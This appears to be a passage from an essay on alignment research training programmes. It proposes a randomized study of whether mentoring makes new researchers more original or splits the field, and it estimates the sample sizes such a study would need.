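Mentoring doesn't necessarily unite a field, either. If the mentors belong to rival schools, their pupils may continue the rivalry, so apprenticeship could prevent new schools from forming but preserve the old ones. Shared training in experimental methods, like the phage course, might avoid this.

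### What a proper test would measure

A test would have to begin before training. Applicants would write down what they think the alignment problem is, what they are assuming and what they would work on without guidance, then do so again at the end of the programme and a few years later. Readers who did not know which programme anyone had attended would then judge how similar the statements were to one another and to existing agendas.

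To help separate the effect of mentoring from that of selection, a programme could assign participants by lot to a specialist mentor, a generalist like Shimi or a group that mainly teaches itself, as at AFFINE. If a few suitable applicants lost the draw because there were too few places, their later work would show what such people do without a programme. Lots could also decide which specialist each participant gets. Participants with rival mentors should then move towards their own mentors' views if mentors pass on their assumptions, or towards one another if Wentworth is right about the common obstacle.

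Pivotal puts a lot of weight on a good match, so purely random matching would probably lead to some unhappy pairs. Participants could instead name several mentors they would accept, and the organisers could pick one of them at random.

The test should measure whether entrants fragment the field as well as how original they become. To measure fragmentation, researchers would have to read later papers and see whether entrants and other groups used each other's results. They would also have to follow people who left alignment. If everyone with an unusual view leaves the field, those who remain will seem to have converged even though nobody changed their mind.

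The test would need far more people than Refine had. If 10 per cent of participants with specialist mentors started a new agenda, and 30 per cent of those with generalist mentors did, a study would need about 62 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a difference that large at the usual significance level. MATS takes nearly that many in a single cohort. PIBBSS would need about seven years at the rate of its first three summers.
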